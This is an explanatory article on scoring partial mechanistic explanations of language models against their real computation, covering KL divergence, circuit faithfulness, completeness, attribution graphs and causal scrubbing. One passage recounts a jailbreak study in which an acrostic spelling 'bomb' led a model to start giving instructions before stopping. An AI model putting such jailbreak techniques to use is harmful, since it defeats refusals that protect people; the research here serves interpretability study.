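# Measuring how close a partial mechanistic explanation comes to a model's real computation

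## What is a partial mechanistic explanation, and what is it supposed to be close to?

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes which internal parts of the network produce a behaviour and what each part computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations by breaking a network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out this sequence.

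Nearly all mechanistic explanations of large language models are partial, meaning that they leave out parts of the network, describe parts coarsely, or get parts wrong. Calling such explanations true or false is little help, because some come much closer to the network's real computation than others, and anyone who wants to rely on one needs to know how close it comes. Philosophers of science began studying the general problem of closeness to the truth, or "truthlikeness", in the early 1960s. Interpretability researchers have developed their own scores for how close an explanation comes.

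### Parts of a network and how researchers test them

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats a language model as the network alone, a function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A mechanistic explanation has to account for why the network returns those probabilities.

The network turns text into probabilities using only arithmetic. Training fixes a large set of numbers, called weights. The numbers the network then computes from a particular text are called activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the program's memory while it runs.

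Most language models are transformers, in which each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers consist of heads that work in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and process each token's stream separately.

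A single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they think represent something, such as the state of Texas or a request for a weapon. The notion is useful, but Olah concedes that a satisfying definition is hard to find. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour.

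To find out whether a component matters, researchers change its activity and watch the output. Ablation replaces the activity with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is a more controlled version of the last option. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activity with the saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The swap changes only the landmark and keeps the language and sentence form the same, whereas zeroing a component can also spoil the answer because the component tracks, say, the fact that the text is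 in English.

The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Suppose a component becomes active only when two earlier components, X and Y, are both working normally. Corrupting either one in a normal run breaks the result, which shows that both matter. Putting normal activity for X into a corrupted run restores nothing, because Y is still corrupted. If either X or Y were enough on its own, corrupting just one in a normal run would have no visible effect, but restoring just one in a corrupted run would.

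Transformers contain either-or arrangements like this. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over a head's role when an experimenter ablates it. In one measured case, the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A weak ablation result is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant. Results also depend on the replacement value, the output measure and the reference inputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that this dependence is often left implicit.

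### KL divergence

Many of these experiments end with two sets of output probabilities, one from the full model and one from the altered model or the proposed circuit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, turns the difference into one number. For a full model with probabilities P and a circuit with probabilities Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over the possible outputs x. Suppose there are only two outputs, a refusal and an answer. On some request the full model refuses with probability 0.9 and answers with probability 0.1, while the circuit refuses with probability 0.8 and answers with probability 0.2. Then

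D = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037.

A circuit that refuses half the time has a divergence of 0.368. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions, P and Q, are equal. Swapping them generally changes the divergence, in one example from 0.037 to 0.044.

A circuit that refuses with probability 0.99 scores 0.144, almost four times worse than the circuit at 0.8, though its refusal probability is slightly closer to 0.9. It gives a probability of only 0.01 to an answer that the full model produces one time in ten, and KL divergence penalises that heavily. The score measures how closely the circuit matches the model, so it doesn't improve even though refusing more often might be desirable.

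*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses a search program that removes connections from a network while keeping KL divergence low. One reason for using KL divergence is that it works for any next-token task without a specified right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a drawback, which is that it also measures variation in the output that the experimenter may not care about.

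### Omission, coarseness and error

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is useful for distinguishing the ways an explanation can fall short. The researchers traced features through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model made by Anthropic. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The trace contained a two-step route in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". The trace also contained a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

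An account that mentions only the two-step route is true as far as it goes. Its fault is omission.

An explanation can also be too coarse. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand and gave each group a label such as "Texas". One feature in that group responds to law and government in Texas. The label is correct and detailed enough for this prompt, but the missing detail could matter on a prompt about Texan courts.

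An incorrect explanation is worse than either, because adding detail can't fix it and it has to be withdrawn. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its refusals, in which the initial letters of several words spelled "bomb". The model wrote the word out and began to give instructions before it stopped. The trace indicated that separate operations each promoted some of the letters, and that no internal representation combined them before the word appeared in the output. This contradicts the natural explanation that the model first put the word together internally, recognized the danger and complied anyway.

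In practice, omissions easily lead to errors. A circuit diagram may correctly show components that produce a behaviour but leave out others that also contribute, and a reader may well conclude that only the components shown produce it.

A partial explanation can leave out much of a model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues reported in March 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million learned features. GPT-4's predictions deteriorated to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, which shows that it had been using what the dictionary failed to capture.

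### A target whose low-level truth is already known

To measure how close an explanation comes to the truth, we need something to compare it with. In most sciences, we don't have all the facts. A physicist, for example, has no complete list of facts about particles to check a theory against. For neural networks, however, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that there is an obvious sense in which people already know all the low-level causal facts. The weights and the rules for combining them account for every output. Researchers can also measure and alter any activation exactly, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather.

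A model's weights are already a true and complete explanation of its computation. They reproduce the model perfectly, with a KL divergence of zero on every input, but hardly anyone would learn from them why the model refused a request. Researchers lack a true description at a level that people can use. Geiger and colleagues ask when a simple, intelligible algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of the network's known but opaque details. Under their theory, the algorithm and the network should respond alike when an experimenter intervenes on both in corresponding ways.

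Defining the target of an explanation requires choosing a vocabulary. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made the first serious attempt to define truthlikeness, built on Alfred Tarski's theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes the approach: one first fixes a language, and the target is then the set of all true sentences in that language. For a network, the target is the complete true description in a stated vocabulary, such as attention heads and signals, features, or individual weights. "Close to the truth about this network" has no definite meaning until someone states the vocabulary. Researchers still dispute whether one vocabulary is the correct one, because neurons and heads correspond so poorly to single functions.

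Knowing the weights does not make the higher-level target easy to find. Olah stresses that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so nobody can check a proposed description by running the network on every input. Any experiment covers only some prompts and will miss a mechanism that those prompts don't activate.

### Closeness to the truth, probability and vagueness

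The Encyclopedia's standard illustration is the number of planets in the solar system, which is 8. "There are 9 planets" is false, but much closer to the truth than "there are 9 billion planets". True statements can also differ in how close they are to the whole truth. "Between 7 and 9" is closer than "0 or more", which is almost uninformative. Some false statements even seem closer to the truth than some true ones. "The number of planets is not 9" is true, but someone who believes there are exactly 9 arguably understands the solar system better than someone who knows only that the number isn't 9.

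"0 or more" also shows why truthlikeness is not probability. The statement is certain, so its probability is 1, but it brings an inquirer almost no closer to the complete answer. Truthlikeness is how much a statement resembles that answer, whereas probability is how likely the statement is to be true on the evidence. The two often conflict because an added detail can increase the resemblance but is also another chance to be wrong. For example, "some components of this network affect whether it refuses" is almost certainly true. A detailed circuit for refusal is much less likely to be entirely correct, but it may be much closer to the target even with mistakes in it.

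Closeness to the truth is also different from vagueness. *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness*, a supplement to the Encyclopedia's entry, gives the example of Alan, who is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is 178 cm tall" is clearly false but very close to the truth. "Alan is tall" is a borderline claim, nearer to clearly true than to clearly false, but it gives less of the truth about his height. The same distinction applies to claims about a network. If ablating a head lowers the refusal rate by 41 percentage points, "it lowers the rate by 40 points" is false but close to the truth, while "the head is fairly important for refusal" is hard to dispute but gives an engineer little information.

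### Three claims about refusal

A small invented case makes it possible to compare different measures on the same material. Imagine a language model that refuses most dangerous requests. Its activations contain a danger signal, a feature that is active when a request is dangerous. The vocabulary has three atomic claims, meaning claims not built out of simpler ones:

- **A:** head 1 detects a dangerous request, and so produces the danger signal.
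- **B:** head 2 carries the danger signal to the output and produces a refusal.
- **C:** a second path can carry an answer to the output past the danger signal.

All three claims are true by stipulation, but each could hold without the others. If A were false, some other component would supply the signal, and head 2 could still turn it into a refusal. Each claim can be true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete descriptions. The target is the one in the top row, where all three are true.

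| A | B | C | What the description amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | Head 1 detects, head 2 refuses, and an answer can get past: the target |
| true | true | false | Head 1 detects, head 2 refuses, and nothing gets past |
| true | false | true | Head 1 detects, head 2 does not refuse, and an answer can get past |
| true | false | false | Head 1 detects, head 2 does not refuse, and nothing gets past |
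| false | true | true | Another part detects, head 2 refuses, and an answer can get past |
| false | true | false | Another part detects, head 2 refuses, and nothing gets past |
| false | false | true | Neither head has its supposed role, and an answer can get past |
| false | false | false | Neither head has its supposed role, and nothing gets past |

A partial explanation is consistent with only some of these rows. "A and B", which leaves out C, is true and consistent with the top two rows. "At least one of A and B" is also true but less specific, and is consistent with six. "A, B and not C" is consistent with only one row, which is the wrong one, although two of its three claims are right. An engineer who believed it would expect the danger signal to be enough to stop an answer.

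If a researcher starts by giving each row the same probability, the empty statement "A or not A" has probability 1, "A" has 1/2, "A and B" has 1/4, and the target has 1/8. Evidence will shift these figures, but it cannot make "A and B" more probable than "A".

Interventions could test each claim. An experimenter could test A by copying head 1's activity from a run on a dangerous request into a run on a harmless one and checking whether the danger signal appears. They could test B by ablating head 2 and checking whether the model refuses less often. C is harder to test because the second path may be active only on unusual prompts, and ablating it would change nothing on the others.

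Mechanisms in real models are less tidy, but their outline is still recognisable. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) compared prompts that differ in one word ("bomb" against "model") and identified detection heads, whose attention shifts to the harmful word. They also identified refusal heads and MLP neurons whose output during a reply points in the direction of refusal. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads' contribution, and removing the MLP neurons weakened it more.

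Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied 18 pairs of models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A simple classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts more easily using the output of attention layers than that of MLP layers, but the MLP layers contributed more of the push towards refusal in every trained model. This is compatible with Chu and colleagues' result, because they selected the individual heads most aligned with refusal, while Weng and colleagues compared whole groups of layers. The results suggest that "head 2" in the invented case represents something that lies largely outside the attention heads in a real model.

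A model can also detect a harmful request without refusing it, so A and B need to be separate claims. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, at every layer of a multilingual model, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanies refusal. The model detected harm uniformly across languages but refused unevenly.

As for C, Lindsey and colleagues found competing circuits in their jailbreak case, one promoting compliance and the other refusal. They also found several mechanisms running in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated.

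## How is a circuit scored against the whole model?

Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating every other part of the network and comparing what is left with the full model. Most scores are based on three criteria, faithfulness, completeness and minimality, from a study of how one small model completes a particular kind of sentence.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others steer attention away from the repeated name so that heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

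The measure of performance is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name, "Mary", minus the logit of the wrong one, "John". A logit is the raw score a network gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. These averages preserve the sentence's grammar but remove the information about which name is repeated. If F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's, faithfulness is measured by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, and a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's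 performance. The circuit's average corresponds to the right name being about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 35 times for the full model.

The 26 heads relied on the MLP layers to do this. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running, and when they knocked out all but the first, the model could no longer do the task.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the right answer, either of which is enough. A circuit that contains only one route matches the model perfectly. But if an experimenter removes that route from both, the circuit fails while the model still gets the answer through the other route. Wang and colleagues therefore defined a circuit as complete if it still matches the model when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit C, the incompleteness score |F(C∖K)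 − F(M∖K)| should be small, where M is the model and ∖K means "with K removed". They found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where knocking out all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads took over.

Testing every subset is impractical, because even 26 heads have about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the circuit passed. They then searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time to K, and found subsets whose removal made the circuit and the model behave very differently. The incompleteness scores reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.

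Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each component v, there should be some subset K of the circuit such that, once K is removed, removing v as well changes the circuit's performance considerably. Removing K first allows a part with a backup to still count as needed. Every head in the circuit passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

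Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that make the model less likely to output the right name. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete.

### Later versions of the three criteria

Later researchers have looked for tests that need less computation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses statistical tests that don't search through subsets. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "completeness" for a single experiment, which ablates the circuit and checks whether the model does as badly as it does with everything ablated. On this scale, a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The experiment would detect another route outside the circuit that can do the same task, but it covers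 only one of the subsets in the original definition, the one where K is the whole circuit.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts. Fourteen of the circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but ablating the circuit reduced the probability of the right word at least fivefold in only 11 cases. So on some prompts, the model kept more than a fifth of the right word's probability without the circuit, even though the circuit was enough to reproduce the prediction.

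Researchers now often judge minimality by size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the fraction of the network's connections that a circuit keeps, and compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. All 75 of its circuits outperformed every random set they were compared with. This test helps rule out worthless circuits, but passing it is only weak evidence that a circuit is good.

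### Why a score above 100% is possible

The figure of 87% is the circuit's performance divided by the model's, so a circuit gets credit for anything the network would score with every component ablated. The version now common in the field subtracts that baseline:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated).

Take the invented refusal model from the previous section, and measure it by the logit for refusing minus the logit for answering. Suppose that on dangerous requests the full model scores 4.0, a circuit made of heads 1 and 2 scores 3.3, and the fully ablated model scores 0.5. The circuit's faithfulness is

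(3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 80%.

Now suppose the experimenter chooses another replacement value for the ablated parts. The full model still scores 4.0, because nothing in it is ablated, but the circuit scores 4.6 and the fully ablated model −0.5. The same circuit now has a faithfulness of

(4.6 + 0.5) / (4.0 + 0.5) = 5.1 / 4.5 = 113%.

A faithfulness score of 100% means that the circuit performs as well as the model, and a score above 100% means that it performs better. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a closer match. A circuit at 130% outranks one at 100%, although it is as far from the model as a circuit at 70%. Using |1 − faithfulness| instead fixes this, because it measures the gap in either direction. By this measure, the circuit is 0.20 from the model under the first ablation and 0.13 under the second, where it scored 113%.

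A circuit overshoots when the parts outside it, taken together, push against the output. In the invented model, the second path does this by carrying answers past the danger signal, so a circuit without it may refuse more firmly than the model does. *Sparse Transformer* gives the same explanation for its own scores above 1. An engineer who took 113% for an excellent result would miss a sign that the explanation omits a way around the refusal.

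The formula also becomes unreliable when the full model scores about the same as the baseline, because the denominator is then close to zero. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, marks the score as invalid in this case.

### Errors that cancel in an average

Faithfulness usually compares averages over many prompts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts, while the circuit scores 6 on one and 2 on the other. The errors are +2 and −2, which average to zero, so the circuit counts as 100% faithful even though it is wrong on both prompts. Averaging the absolute errors instead gives 2, which is half the model's score.

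The result also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model scores 4 and 1 on two requests, and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Dividing the scores for each request first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Both problems affect the indirect-object circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that it scores much higher when the score is an average of percentages calculated separately for each prompt. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

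KL divergence avoids the cancellation because it is never negative. *MechRL* (2026) rescales it so that a perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. But an average over prompts can still hide a few on which the circuit matches the model very badly.

### Dependence on the ablation

Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness depends heavily on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit in several ways. Ablating single connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only at those the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of particular connections at particular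 positions, and the ablation that best fits this description gave a median score well above 100%.

Miller and colleagues argue that this happens because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Zeroing the other components destroys the information that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to include the parts that work this out. Replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. The researchers confirmed the point in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. It belonged in the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement values came from other prompts. "80% faithful" therefore has no definite meaning until someone states the ablation, much as closeness to the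 truth has no definite meaning without a vocabulary.

One practical response is to report several ablations side by side, as *CircuitKIT* does. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness is a reliable way to choose the better of two circuits. They used four automated methods to find circuits in pretrained language models, paired circuits of equal size, and checked how well each reproduced the model's behaviour on fresh prompts. In most tasks, they measured this by how often the circuit gave the model's answer. When the ablation used replacement values from other prompts, the worse circuit had the better KL faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

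These mistakes led to a modest average performance loss of between about 0.9 and 2 percentage points. The loss could be much larger under zero ablation, where the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 38% to 44% of pairs and the average loss for one method was nearly 12 points. Changing the formula didn't solve the problem, since scores based on logit differences and on probabilities led to similar mistakes.

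Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the conditions of the test. A circuit's components take inputs from the rest of the network, and replacing those inputs puts the components in situations that may never arise in a normal run. A circuit can score well because it copes with the replacements. To test this, the researchers took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had persistently misranked and restored some of the original signals. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on prompts they had not used to find it. This is good evidence that replaced signals contribute to the errors, but it doesn't provide a ready-made fix, because they tried up to 50 restorations per pair. Their standard for the better circuit is also limited, because they measured performance with the rest of the network still ablated.

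### Separating performance from closeness

Researchers have used "faithfulness" for two aims. Some want to find the parts of a model that help it do a task well, while others want to find every part that affects its performance on the task, including parts that make it worse. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, has a separate score for each aim.

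Both scores start from the normalised formula above. A method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and the benchmark plots faithfulness f against the proportion k of connections kept. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under that curve, ∫ f dk, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk, and zero is best. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of about 1.2 at nearly every size, its CPR is about 1.2 and its CMD about 0.2. A method whose circuits score 1.0 throughout has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, so it ranks below the first method on CPR but above it on CMD.

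Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one. Some of their CMD results are below. The name task is the indirect-object task, and the science questions are the harder questions from a school-level multiple-choice set.

| How the method ranks parts of the network | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
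|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Estimated effect of each connection, using averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Estimated effect of each connection, using another input | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same with a more careful estimate | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The estimates in the last three rows come from gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each connection, without a separate experiment for each. The most careful version did best overall. Patching every connection did badly on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures each connection's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method was too slow to run on enough examples, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time don't reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

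The choice of ablation also affects how methods score on the benchmark. The benchmark tests circuits by replacing activity with activity from another input, which gives methods that find circuits with the same kind of replacement an advantage over methods that use averages.

A CMD close to zero is only weak evidence that small circuits match the model, because the integral gives equal weight to every proportion of connections. Circuits that keep more than a tenth of the connections get nine tenths of the weight, and few people could understand a circuit that large. CMD also takes absolute values only after combining the prompts, so opposite errors on different prompts can still cancel.

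*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises another objection. A method that correctly finds components with strong negative effects will include them in its small circuits, which lowers faithfulness and worsens the method's CMD. This penalty is unfair if the goal is to find important components, but reasonable if the goal is to measure how close the circuit comes to the model, since a circuit made largely of components that oppose the behaviour does behave differently from the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes both scores and gives the same advice about when to use each.

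### Attribution graphs

The trace from Dallas to Austin in the previous section came from a different kind of explanation, an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes the method. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reads the residual stream and is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers using a small number of active features. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

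A match half the time is not enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues make a local version for each prompt. They add an error term at every layer and token, equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns at the values recorded from the original model. The local version then gives exactly the original output, but this is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms guarantee the match.

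A circuit can be scored by how much of the output depends on the error terms. Each error term is a node in the graph with arrows going out and none coming in, and nobody can interpret it. Both scores below use the absolute strength of each arrow, scaled so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt through features alone. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes that matter more to the output.

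Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from feature X and 10% from an error node, while X gets 60% from the prompt and 40% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The completeness score lies between 0.6 and 0.9, because it gives X's 40% gap less weight and doesn't multiply the shares along the path. Multiplying lowers the score sharply on long chains. Five steps that are each 90% free of error give a replacement score of only 0.59.

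On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. People read a pruned graph rather than the full one. For a prompt about an acronym, the default pruning reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

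Newer transcoders have made these scores available for other models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Its method fixes the total number of active features per token, and training determines how they are divided among the layers. Averaged over 100 prompts, the resulting graphs had a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617. Despite the high completeness, more than a third of the influence on the output therefore still began at error nodes.

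Comparing such figures across studies is risky, since the models, prompts and numbers of features differ. A replacement score also means little without the number of active features. Zhuo and colleagues found that an older type of transcoder reproduced the MLP outputs worst of the four types they tested but had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, against 360 for their own, which gave influence more paths. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which all of a model's own MLP neurons are used as the features. This leaves nothing for error nodes, so the replacement score is a perfect 1.0, but the graph is as hard to understand as the model.

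The scores also leave out whatever the graph was never meant to explain. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. This omission produces no error node, so it doesn't lower either score. A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to break down attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, supports graphs with attention features for Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS.

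Gaps like these help explain why the method succeeds on only about a quarter of prompts. The Anthropic researchers based that rate on their own judgement of whether they had learned something, not on graph scores.

The graph scores describe influence inside the replacement model, so they also do not establish that the original model works the way the graph depicts. Ameisen and colleagues tested this separately by altering features in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is less reliable about a feature's distant effects than about its immediate ones.

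## How is a claim about what the parts compute scored?

A circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score even if researchers are wrong about what its parts compute. In the invented refusal model, a circuit made of heads 1 and 2 scores 80% whether researchers describe head 1 as a detector of dangerous requests or as a detector of long words. To score the description, an experimenter needs a test whose expected result depends on what the description says. Researchers have devised several such tests, and each misses some kinds of error.

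### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis by swapping components' activity between inputs in ways that should not hurt the model's performance if the hypothesis is true. If head 1 only detects dangerous requests, its activity on a request about bombs should be interchangeable with its activity on a request about poisons. If another component plays no part in refusal, its activity should be interchangeable with its activity on any other request. The method makes as many of these swaps as possible at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

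The researcher draws two diagrams, one of the network's computation and one of the simpler computation it supposedly performs, and states which parts correspond. The algorithm then works backwards from the output. Suppose it starts with a dangerous request in the refusal model. If the explanation is right, head 2 responds only to the danger signal, so the algorithm gives it the signal from a second dangerous request, chosen at random. That signal should also depend only on head 1, so the algorithm computes it from head 1's activity on a third dangerous request and takes all the signal's other inputs from an unrelated request. A single output can therefore mix activity from many inputs, up to 51 in one of Redwood's experiments.

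The score uses the model's loss, a penalty for bad predictions:

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss).

The shuffled loss is the model's loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well as the original.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The basic hypothesis named three heads and what each one checks, such as whether the sequence has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The score was 88% after adding an account of how two of the heads get their information, 84% after adding an account of the third head instead, and 72% after adding both. The score fell because a more specific hypothesis implies more swaps, each of which could expose a mistake.

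A second experiment concerned induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A". A simple account of these heads recovered 35% of the performance. Revising the account, for example by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

Vaguer hypotheses face fewer swaps, so a hypothesis can score 100% while explaining nothing. One example is the hypothesis that every component matters, and so does every detail of its activity. No two inputs are then interchangeable anywhere, so the algorithm changes nothing. The detailed account of the bracket model is far more informative, though it scores 72%.

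Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish features that always occur together in the test data. If every dangerous request in the data is a question and no harmless request is, the claims "head 1 detects danger" and "head 1 detects questions" imply the same swaps and get the same score.

Errors can cancel here too, because the score compares average losses. Suppose a model should add a number to the result of a coin toss, counted as 0 or 1, but its answer is always 1 too high. Someone wrongly proposes that the model ignores the coin. To test this, the algorithm replaces the coin's value with its value from another input. In a quarter of cases, the replacement raises the answer by 1 and the error grows to 2. In another quarter, it lowers the answer to the correct value. The answer stays the same in the remaining half. The average error is still 1, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

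One of the researchers later commented on Redwood Research's post that they had been wrong to think they knew what the scores meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but with much lower scores they couldn't tell whether it was mostly right with minor omissions or basically wrong. Another comment from the team calls the negative results the work's core contribution and says those results led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later.

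### Interchange intervention accuracy

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers who use Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction also make swaps that should change the output, and check whether it changes to the right value.

One hypothesis about a network that adds three digits, x, y and z, might be that it first computes S = x + y, holds S at a particular place in the network, and then adds z. To test this, an experimenter runs the network on 2, 3 and 4, where S is 5 and the answer is 9, and then on 5, 1 and 7, where S is 6. The experimenter copies the activity at the chosen place from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output should now be 6 + 4 = 10. If the place holds only x, the output should be 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, and if the place has no role, the output should still be 9.

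Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that give the predicted output. If 92 of 100 swaps do, the accuracy is 92%. A place with no role would score about 7%, because two random pairs of digits have the same sum about that often. An accuracy of 92% is therefore good evidence that the place carries something close to S.

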